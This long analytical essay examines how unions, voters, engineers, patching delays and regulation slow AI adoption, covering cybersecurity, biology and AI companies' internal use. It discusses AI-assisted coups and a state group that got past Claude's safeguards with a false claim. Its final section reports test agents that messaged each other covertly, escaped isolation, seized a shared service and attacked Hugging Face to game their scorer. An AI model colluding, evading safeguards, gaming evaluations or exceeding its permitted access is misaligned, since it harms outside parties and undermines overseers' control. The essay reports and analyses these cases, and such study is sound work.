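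Members of the actors' union approved their own contract in December 2023 with 78% of the vote (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). Its AI terms mainly required studios to get consent and pay for digital copies of performers. The actors' 2026 contract goes further by restricting "synthetic performers", according to RedShark News. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* defines these as characters that generative AI creates without copying a particular person. A producer may use one only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double. The union expects this test, backed by arbitration, to limit AI performers to a handful of cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*.

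The consent rules are fairly selective because they target a specific harm, the use of someone's face or voice without permission, and leave willing performers free to sell theirs. But they bind only the studios that signed, not a fraudster who clones an actor's voice for a scam. The rule on synthetic performers protects jobs more than it prevents harm, since a studio has to justify even an invented extra that copies and deceives nobody.

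The new contract can guarantee a delay of at most four years, which is its full term. The actual delay could be much shorter if arbitrators accept modest benefits as "significant". As with the docks, there is no accident record to check. The harm at issue is the loss of control over one's own likeness, and nobody seems to have measured whether the 2023 terms reduced it.

### Driverless vehicles

Campaigners against driverless vehicles do cite safety. In the first months of 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, and to the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, helped block bills favourable to the industry in at least eight states. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) lists their arguments as job losses, road safety and local control. The Teamsters promised to fight any "dangerous"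 bill that did not require a human operator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026).

In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run driverless taxis outside New York City. She withdrew the plan on 19 February (Bloomberg, *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion*, 2026), after pushback from lawmakers and labour, according to Streetsblog's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). New York City let its own trial of eight Waymo cars expire at the end of March (Zipper, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, 2026).

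Supporters of a failed bill usually have to wait for the next year's session to try again, so these campaigns delayed legal permission by about a year or more. The delay to actual rides is harder to estimate, because companies would still have needed permits and could not have started everywhere at once.

Waymo's taxis have had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, so the safety argument for delaying them has not held up. Each year's delay probably means more injuries. But that record comes from one company on mapped city roads. It doesn't show that driverless lorries are safe on motorways, or that the next company will be as careful as Waymo rather than less careful, like Cruise.

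Requiring a human operator would burden careful companies as much as careless ones, and would remove most of the savings from driverless cars. A rule based on crash data could distinguish between them. Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) reports that Boston councillors instead proposed an ordinance in October 2025 that would ban self-driving cars until the city had studied the effect on drivers' jobs, and would still require a human safety operator in each car after that. At a rally that July, a Teamsters official had said those jobs were "under attack by Waymo" (GBH (2025)), an objection that even a perfect safety record would not answer.

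### Public unease

Customers can slow a technology without organising. *Putting on the brakes*, a Brookings commentary from the late 2010s, cited American surveys to argue that social norms would hold AI back. Over 70% of drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in an autonomous vehicle, up from about 60% in 2017. Three in five adults were uncomfortable with a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative, and 76% would not want to apply for a job where algorithms evaluated the candidates.

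Survey answers only weakly predict what people will later do. By early 2026, self-driving vehicles had completed 21 million taxi rides in the United States, according to a report mentioned in Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. Some people who reported fear in surveys have presumably changed their minds, though a bold minority could account for many of those rides.

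People's fear also doesn't always match the danger. The motoring organisation behind the driver survey attributed the increase to publicity about accidents, and one notorious crash can put people off every company's cars, including the safest. But reluctance to let an algorithm judge job applications may be sensible when applicants cannot see how it works.

Social disapproval works best on people who care what others think of them and whose behaviour others can see. A criminal working alone has no colleagues to disapprove. At work, disapproval may lead employees to hide their AI use rather than stop, since many already hide it.

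### Abuses of power that need many helpers

The case that resistance slows dangerous uses more than beneficial ones is strongest where a dangerous act requires many people's help and those people can see its purpose. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse, stall or warn others. This dependence could make an attempt to seize power fail, while doing little to hinder a lawful and popular plan.

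Some coups have failed after workers, officials or security forces refused to cooperate. In March 1920, right-wing troops took Berlin and installed a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. Workers held a general strike, many officials would not follow Kapp's orders, and the government collapsed within days. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed on its third day.

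A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 100 people, each has a 2% chance of exposing it, and a single leak would end it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 10 people, that chance rises to about 82%. These figures are invented, and real people don't decide independently, since one colonel's refusal may encourage others and one execution may silence them.

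Forethought worries that a leader would no longer have to persuade soldiers or officials to help if AI systems could do their jobs and obeyed only that leader. The essay describes a hypothetical government that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first when they conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Strikes would also lose their force, because AI could do the strikers' work. Each office that replaces its staff with AI to save money also removes some of the people who might have refused to help with a coup, even if nobody is planning one when the automation begins.

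This check may also have been weaker historically than it seems. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so most soldiers only had to stay in their barracks. Leaders can also replace people who refuse. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him, and the troops went in under other commanders. The failed coups are also a biased sample, since they are famous partly because refusal worked.

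People sometimes refuse rightful orders too. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many Southern officials obstructed integration for years. Human discretion is a selective friction only if people resist wrongful orders more often than rightful ones, and whether they do depends on who they are.

Perhaps the most important objection is that AI could be a better check than humans. Threats of execution would not deter a model trained to obey the law, and Forethought recommends building systems that refuse to help with coups. But whoever controls a model's training could change every copy at once, whereas soldiers have to be won over one by one. Forethought therefore also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

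The danger Forethought describes requires AI that is far more capable than the systems of 2025 and widely deployed in armies and governments. But a government can already ask for more obedient software. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published contract documents in which the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the phrase is not in their contract, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording in an early draft. According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. A low refusal rate can allow legitimate military work that a commercial model may refuse, but it could also remove refusals that protect people.

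### Google's engineers, from Project Maven to 2026

Military AI requires the help of engineers, and in 2018 some of them refused to give it. Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

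Google removed that promise from its website in February 2025, less than seven years later. The revolt delayed the Pentagon much less than it delayed Google, because Maven continued with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

Staff tried again in 2026, after the Pentagon demanded that AI companies accept any lawful use of their models. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse requests involving domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had insisted on the same limits. OpenAI made its own deal hours after the government punished Anthropic (Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). At least one senior employee, the hardware and robotics leader Caitlin Kalinowski, left over the dispute. After a public backlash, including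 customer boycotts, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Protest may have led to tighter wording, but it didn't stop the deal.

Google's staff achieved even less. Nearly 600 signed a letter when news of a classified Pentagon deal leaked in April, and the number later reached about 1,000. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The contract states that the technology is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but lawyers told Fortune that this did not bind the Pentagon. The contract also requires Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. The Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner spent two months trying to prevent the deal and later described the attempt in *Why I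 Left Google DeepMind*.

Others followed. Sofia Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the deal, and resigned in October (interviewed in Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026)). The BBC found several more who had left or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). On 12 November, two unions asked a British government body to order a ballot on union recognition for roughly 1,000 DeepMind staff (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)). If the unions win, staff would have a permanent means of bargaining for the first time, but the bargaining might not cover military contracts.

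Google's employees lost leverage between 2018 and 2026 for several reasons. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened their position, and that Google had made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google could also argue that its competitors had accepted the same terms, since it was one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks (EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026)). A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that AI was reducing the number of employees across the industry, which made the 2018 revolt harder to repeat. This is a small example of what Forethought fears, because a company that needs fewer engineers has fewer people who can refuse to do the work.

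These refusals targeted dangerous uses more precisely than anything in the dockworkers' contract, because staff objected to specific uses and mostly weren't protecting their own jobs. Resigning is less precise than refusing one project, however, because people who leave over weapons also stop contributing to the company's peaceful work. Liguori, for example, had joined DeepMind to help electricity grids route power more efficiently. Those who remain may also be less inclined to object next time.

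### Votes against data centres

Opposition to data centres is far more widespread than protest by engineers, and much less concerned with what AI does. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of voters overall rejected data centre development. In Ohio, ten cities and villages changed their charters to restrict large projects, several with more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

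Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were worried about electricity costs, land use, local control, pollution and water. These are reasonable concerns for people who live next to a data centre, but they have almost nothing to do with whether its computers run a cancer screening tool or a surveillance system. If the votes reduce computing capacity, they delay all the uses that depend on it, including non-AI uses such as video streaming.

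It isn't clear that local votes against data centres will reduce capacity by much. Nobody seems to have measured how much capacity the votes have delayed, and a company that one town turns away can try another, or sometimes build there anyway. A Michigan farm town voted down a giant data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, but construction began weeks later, according to a Fortune headline from May 2026. State-wide bans would be harder to avoid. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction, and Texas's governor-elect urged her predecessor to impose one until the legislature could act.

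If computing capacity did become scarce, the effect on different uses would depend on who got less of it. Training the largest models requires the most machines, so a shortage might slow new capabilities more than everyday uses. It would barely affect a criminal running a small open-weight model. But safety tests and automated patching also need computing power, and a company short of it may first cut the work that earns the least money.

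## Attackers and defenders

Attackers and defenders both use AI to look for flaws in software, so cybersecurity offers the clearest comparison of how fast dangerous and protective uses spread. Unlike a criminal gang, a hospital may have a purchasing office, an insurer and a union, and it must keep patients' monitors working while it updates their software.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's owner did not intend, such as run commands on a server. Suppose a researcher finds one in a program that hospitals use. She confirms it is real and reports it privately to the maintainers, who write and release a fix, called a patch. Each hospital then has to hear about the patch, check that it won't break anything, and install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage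 of it.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searching code for mistakes | Very little |
| Confirmation | Reproducing the flaw, spotting duplicate reports | Judging whether it matters |
| Patch | Drafting and testing code | Agreeing on a fix that doesn't break other software |
| Release | Writing notices | Keeping the flaw secret until everyone is ready |
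| Installation | Finding the affected machines | Approving downtime, replacing old software |
| Exploit | Writing and adapting attack code | Choosing targets, staying hidden |

The period of exposure is the time during which an attacker could break into a particular organisation:

exposure = day of installation − day of first working exploit

If an organisation installs a patch before anyone has an exploit, its exposure is zero. Attackers often start work on an exploit when the patch is released, because they can then compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

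In a hypothetical case, attackers need 20 days after a patch is released to build an exploit, and a hospital needs 30 days to install the patch, so the hospital is exposed for 10 days. Both sides then adopt AI. The attackers now need 1 day, but the hospital still needs 25 because most of its time goes to testing and approvals. The hospital is now exposed for 24 days, even though both sides are faster.

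Real attackers often don't wait for a patch. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 884 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in 2025. Attackers began exploiting about 29% of these on or before the day the flaw became public. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that organisations had fully fixed only 54% of a set of exploited flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and that the median fix took 32 days. VulnCheck's 29% figure overstates the danger from a typical flaw, because it covers only flaws known to have been exploited, and most flaws never are.

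### More flaws than anyone can fix

The best evidence on how AI affects defenders comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partner organisations had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their software in about a month. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

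Few of these had led to a patch. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts flaws of every severity and gives 1,596 reported and 97 fixed, or about 6%. The numbers are low partly because the counts are early, and maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

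Organisations that found flaws in their own code fixed them much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 in three weeks, using a less capable model that was already on general sale. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, while an outsider has to persuade a volunteer to do it. The delay therefore seems to come mainly from coordination between strangers, which a better model does little to speed up.

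By about the fifth month, the backlog had grown. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed. By either count, the maintainers had fixed less than 2% of what the model found. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own products, but these counts come from Anthropic's records.

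Some of the 98% of findings that have not been fixed may not be dangerous. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger listed as fixed. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, examined five findings from Mythos, and only one was a vulnerability. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic had withheld the details outsiders would need to judge for themselves, and denied that Mythos was better at this work than other models.

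If only Anthropic knows about an unpatched flaw, the flaw exposes no one until an attacker finds it independently or steals Anthropic's list. Garrity found that maintainers had already patched 18 flaws by the time Anthropic reported them, which shows that other people find the same flaws.

### Who gains first

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, predicts that attackers will benefit from AI first. A defender has to protect every way into a system, and an attacker needs only one of them. AI can help attackers do research, search for flaws and deceive staff in fewer steps. Defenders' work is harder to shorten because checking alerts and installing patches requires several teams to cooperate, and a careless change can take down the system they are trying to protect.

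The consultation says defenders may gain an advantage in the longer term if investment is sustained, because they could use AI to monitor systems continuously and to design and test safer software. It compares this with the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet much faster than they secured them, partly because new capabilities were easy to demonstrate and security was hard to measure. Companies changed their habits only after major break-ins. The consultation also says there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's abilities in cybersecurity. Its forecast is therefore expert judgement about a mechanism, and it includes no estimate of how large the attackers' advantage is or how long it will last.

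The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. Attackers rely on deception to enter a system and manipulate it unnoticed, and AI is good at detecting them, especially in large organisations with a lot of data to learn from. Maschmeyer concludes that automation makes the least difference when states attack well-protected targets and the most when small groups attack weak ones.

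Two incidents illustrate the argument. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 targets, but succeeded against only a few. Claude used mostly known tools that good defences can detect, and it sometimes made up passwords. A small group later used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but needed more than 1,000 prompts to guide the models. Hackers using traditional methods had stolen more than 15 times as much from the same government a month earlier.

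Maschmeyer published this theory on 8 April 2026, a day after Anthropic launched Glasswing, but most of its evidence ends in early 2025 and some of it is already out of date. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks. It also built an exploit for wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that models struggle to produce original attacks. It is less clear whether models can stay hidden, because a simulation is easier than a network whose staff are looking for intruders.

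But Maschmeyer and the National Academies largely agree about patching. Maschmeyer's forecast assumes that organisations install patches, though Maschmeyer concedes that the pace is "often determined by bureaucracy and fragmented responsibilities". If organisations don't install them, attackers may win even if the technology suits defenders better. Maschmeyer also expects small organisations that can't afford advanced defences to suffer most. Both accounts therefore predict more danger for a clinic or a town council.

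Ordinary criminals also face frictions in adopting AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas, in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), studied discussions on underground forums and found little sign that AI was turning unskilled members into capable hackers. Criminals had adopted it mainly for schemes that were already automated, such as spam and social media bots. A fraudster whose old method still works has little reason to learn a new one. Because no safeguard causes this delay, it could end as soon as somebody sells a convenient tool. The forums also reveal little about the most skilled groups, which have no need to discuss their work there.

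Surveys by security companies usually give a more alarming picture, but they are weak evidence. The companies sell protection against the threat they are measuring. Their respondents can report only the attacks they noticed, and a person who receives a well-written phishing email usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. Warnings from AI companies need the same caution. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August letter in which those two companies, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others said organisations had only months to prepare. The signatories know the technology well, but many sell either the AI or the defences. Network sensors provide better data because they record actual traffic, though they mostly count attempts rather than successful break-ins.

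### Early access for defenders

Differential access means giving trusted defenders a capability earlier or more fully than the public. It is one of the few frictions whose purpose is to be selective. Glasswing does this by choosing which organisations get access. Anthropic started with about 50 partners and later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

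Anthropic chose Glasswing partners whose software many other organisations depend on, so one repair at a partner can protect millions of people. But with 200 organisations, the programme still leaves out most countries and nearly every hospital, school and small firm. Organisations without access benefit when a supplier patches its product, but they still have to install the patches themselves, and they can't use the model to find mistakes in how they have set up their own networks.

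OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, lets approved companies and people who verify their identity use its models for security work that the ordinary versions may refuse. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, and it limited the most powerful functions to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Anthropic has a similar verification programme for security professionals.

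An identity check would at least have tested the Chinese group's false claim to work for a cybersecurity company, which it used to get past Claude's safeguards. Such a check would probably stop an amateur, but an intelligence service can set up a convincing front company or steal an approved user's account. Among defenders, an employee of a well-known security firm may get through quickly, but students and independent researchers, who find many flaws, could wait much longer if they have no employer to vouch for them.

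None of these checks applies to people running open-weight models, so the head start lasts only until those models catch up. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute cited estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading closed models. If that lag also holds for hacking, they would match Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. By the fifth month of the head start, maintainers had fixed under 2% of the findings in open-source software. Defenders may therefore have had enough time to find most of the flaws, but far too little to fix them.

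The lag may be shorter still for some tasks. In April 2026 the security company AISLE gave small, cheap models the sections of code that contained some of Mythos's best-known discoveries, and several of them, including open-weight models, recognised the flaws. AISLE has an interest in this result, because it sells a competing system. The test was also easier than Mythos's task, because much of the work of finding a flaw is knowing which few lines to examine among millions. But an attacker who can afford to run a cheap model over a large amount of code may not need to know so precisely where to look. The National Academies' consultation similarly judged that access limits in general may gain time but are unlikely to last.

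### The PHP flaws

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. The history of that fix shows that little of the delay had to do with technology.

A developer working for the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024. The security team considered several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree. Nobody knew of a working attack, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

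AI-assisted audits ended the stalemate. On 11 August 2026 Calif, a security company working under an OpenAI programme, reported an attack that worked, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. Fixing it became the foundation's top priority, but the patch took another 71 days. AI helps the PHP team check reports and group duplicates, while a person makes every decision and works on every patch. AI also adds to the team's workload. Between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

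The developers gave the patch to the largest web hosting companies first, so they could protect many sites before the flaws became public. This was another case of differential access, and it depended on everyone keeping the secret. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes how the arrangement began to fail in the final two days. Rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. Then, according to the foundation, the software company Chainguard released the fix to its own customers before the agreed time, which let attackers study it while everyone else waited. The foundation brought the public release forward by a day, to 21 October.

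*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, before the leak. Someone had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. If those early attempts used a working exploit, an organisation that took Verizon's median of 32 days to install the patch would have been exposed for 36 days. On the day of the release, website operators were still working out whether they used PHP and where to get the update (InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

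The disaster many people feared did not follow. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted attempts to use the flaws from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days and found no sign of mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that another group's sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts by 26 October. The only confirmed successes at that point were against a researcher's decoy servers, which were deliberately easy to attack. One security company blamed the flaws for an attack on a European government agency, then withdrew the claim.

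Two days later Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls, leading to a breach of a network connected to the US government. Given the earlier retraction, this single report deserves some caution, but a few skilled intrusions would be consistent with the lack of mass attacks. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, attributes the lack of mass attacks to large hosts being warned early and to the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit.

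The organisations least able to protect themselves remain exposed. One analysis identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive the official patch. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems may never be patched. Those systems would stay exposed indefinitely, and a better exploit could appear at any time.

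### Withheld cryptographic findings

Defenders usually have to understand a flaw to fix it, so keeping the details secret delays them as well as attackers. Cryptography can be an exception. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government about the findings and restricted access to them, and they are not publishing their methods.

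The post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, already provide a replacement. They are designed to withstand future quantum computers, rely on different mathematics, and do not share the weaknesses. A bank can switch to them without knowing how the old cryptography fails, so withholding the details of the attack could delay attackers while barely delaying the switch. A software flaw is much harder to keep secret while fixing it, because the patch itself reveals the flaw.

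The secrecy still has drawbacks. The bank can't judge how urgent the change is or which of its systems to convert first, and independent cryptographers can't check whether related methods have the same problem. Capable rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States also do research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards against their models helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could hinder academic researchers, who test cryptography by trying to break it, unless the companies make exceptions.

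The restriction at least depends on how much harm publication could do. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. The December findings concern systems that are in use, although the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

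The benefit of the secrecy will depend on how quickly everyone else switches. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what the weaknesses are, and they expect to finish converting their systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. A hospital with old equipment and no cryptographers will probably take much longer.

### Biology

A biological attack, unlike a cyberattack, requires materials and a laboratory. It also requires practical skill, and an AI model can supply only part of that. Experiments fail for reasons that are hard to put into words, and each failure delays the work by days or weeks.

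Protective work also has to pass through laboratories, trials and approval. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, 340 days later. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days. Most of the remaining time went on testing the vaccine and preparing to make it in quantity. The trials were worthwhile, because giving a harmful vaccine to millions of healthy people would be a disaster. But while they are required, faster design alone does little for defenders. Better masks, cleaner indoor air and earlier detection of outbreaks do not need drug trials.

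The relative delay in biology therefore depends largely on whether AI can replace laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

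This result is only weak reassurance, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may help novices more.

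AI helps much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on questions about biology that could serve good or bad purposes. In 2025, Anthropic reported an intermediate result, with people using its Claude Opus 4 model scoring about 2.5 times as high as a control group on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The three studies measured different things, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that AI has weakened the knowledge barrier far more than the practical skill barrier. Automated laboratories that run experiments to order could weaken the skill barrier too, unless they screen customers' requests.

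Screening DNA orders adds friction at one of the remaining physical steps. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Most orders match nothing on the list, so screening barely delays most scientists, while a company can hold a suspicious order until someone has investigated it. In principle, this is among the most selective frictions available, because it applies whatever AI model the customer used and its burden rises with the danger of the order.

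Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but a customer can try to avoid screening by looking for one that does not. Suppliers that screen also pay for checks that their competitors can skip. A 2024 US framework required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed EU-wide rules in December 2025, and in early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory for American suppliers.

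AI can also test the screening itself. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past some screening software. The team had privately warned the software's makers, most of whom improved their tools before the paper was published. The updated tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The process was much the same as for the PHP patch, but this repair was easier to complete because only a few companies had to install it.

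## AI companies' use of their own systems

Few organisations can adopt a new AI model as quickly as the company that built it. Internal deployment is an AI company's use of its own models, including ones it has not released. Programmers use the models to write code, researchers use them to run experiments, and safety teams test what they can do before customers get them.

### Why so little slows it down

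A hospital that wants a new model has to find the money, negotiate a contract, check the supplier's security and connect the model to old software. The company that made the model can skip most of this. It has no outside buyer to persuade, and its own engineers wrote much of the software the model will work with. Many of its staff are programmers and researchers with an obvious use for the tool. A mistake that stays inside the company also leaves no outside victim to sue.

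Many safety rules apply only when a company releases a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but during development only for models that reached the more dangerous "Critical" level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers externally deployed models, but covers internal use only "in some cases". Governments have filled part of this gap. California's SB 53 covers risks from internal use. Lawyers still dispute how far the EU's research exemption reaches.

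AI companies are the first to use the newest and least understood models. These models may have access to source code, research plans and the computers that train later models, so a misaligned model could in principle weaken its own supervision or pass its faults on to its successor. Testing adds another danger because, to measure the most a model can do, companies often switch off safeguards that the public version would have.

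### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, could break into software. The company never intended to release the prototype, so a rule about releases would not have covered it. In each of 898 tasks, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet, but they could all reach a shared internal service that had security flaws.

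METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched found a way to leave each other messages through the shared service. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

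Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. METR reports that the agents worked out how to produce the secret strings within hours. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

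The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private collections of code and saw some internal data. OpenAI says its own customers' data were unaffected. The company took a long time to realise what was happening, despite several warnings.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
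| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test in which agents are misusing the shared service. The on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
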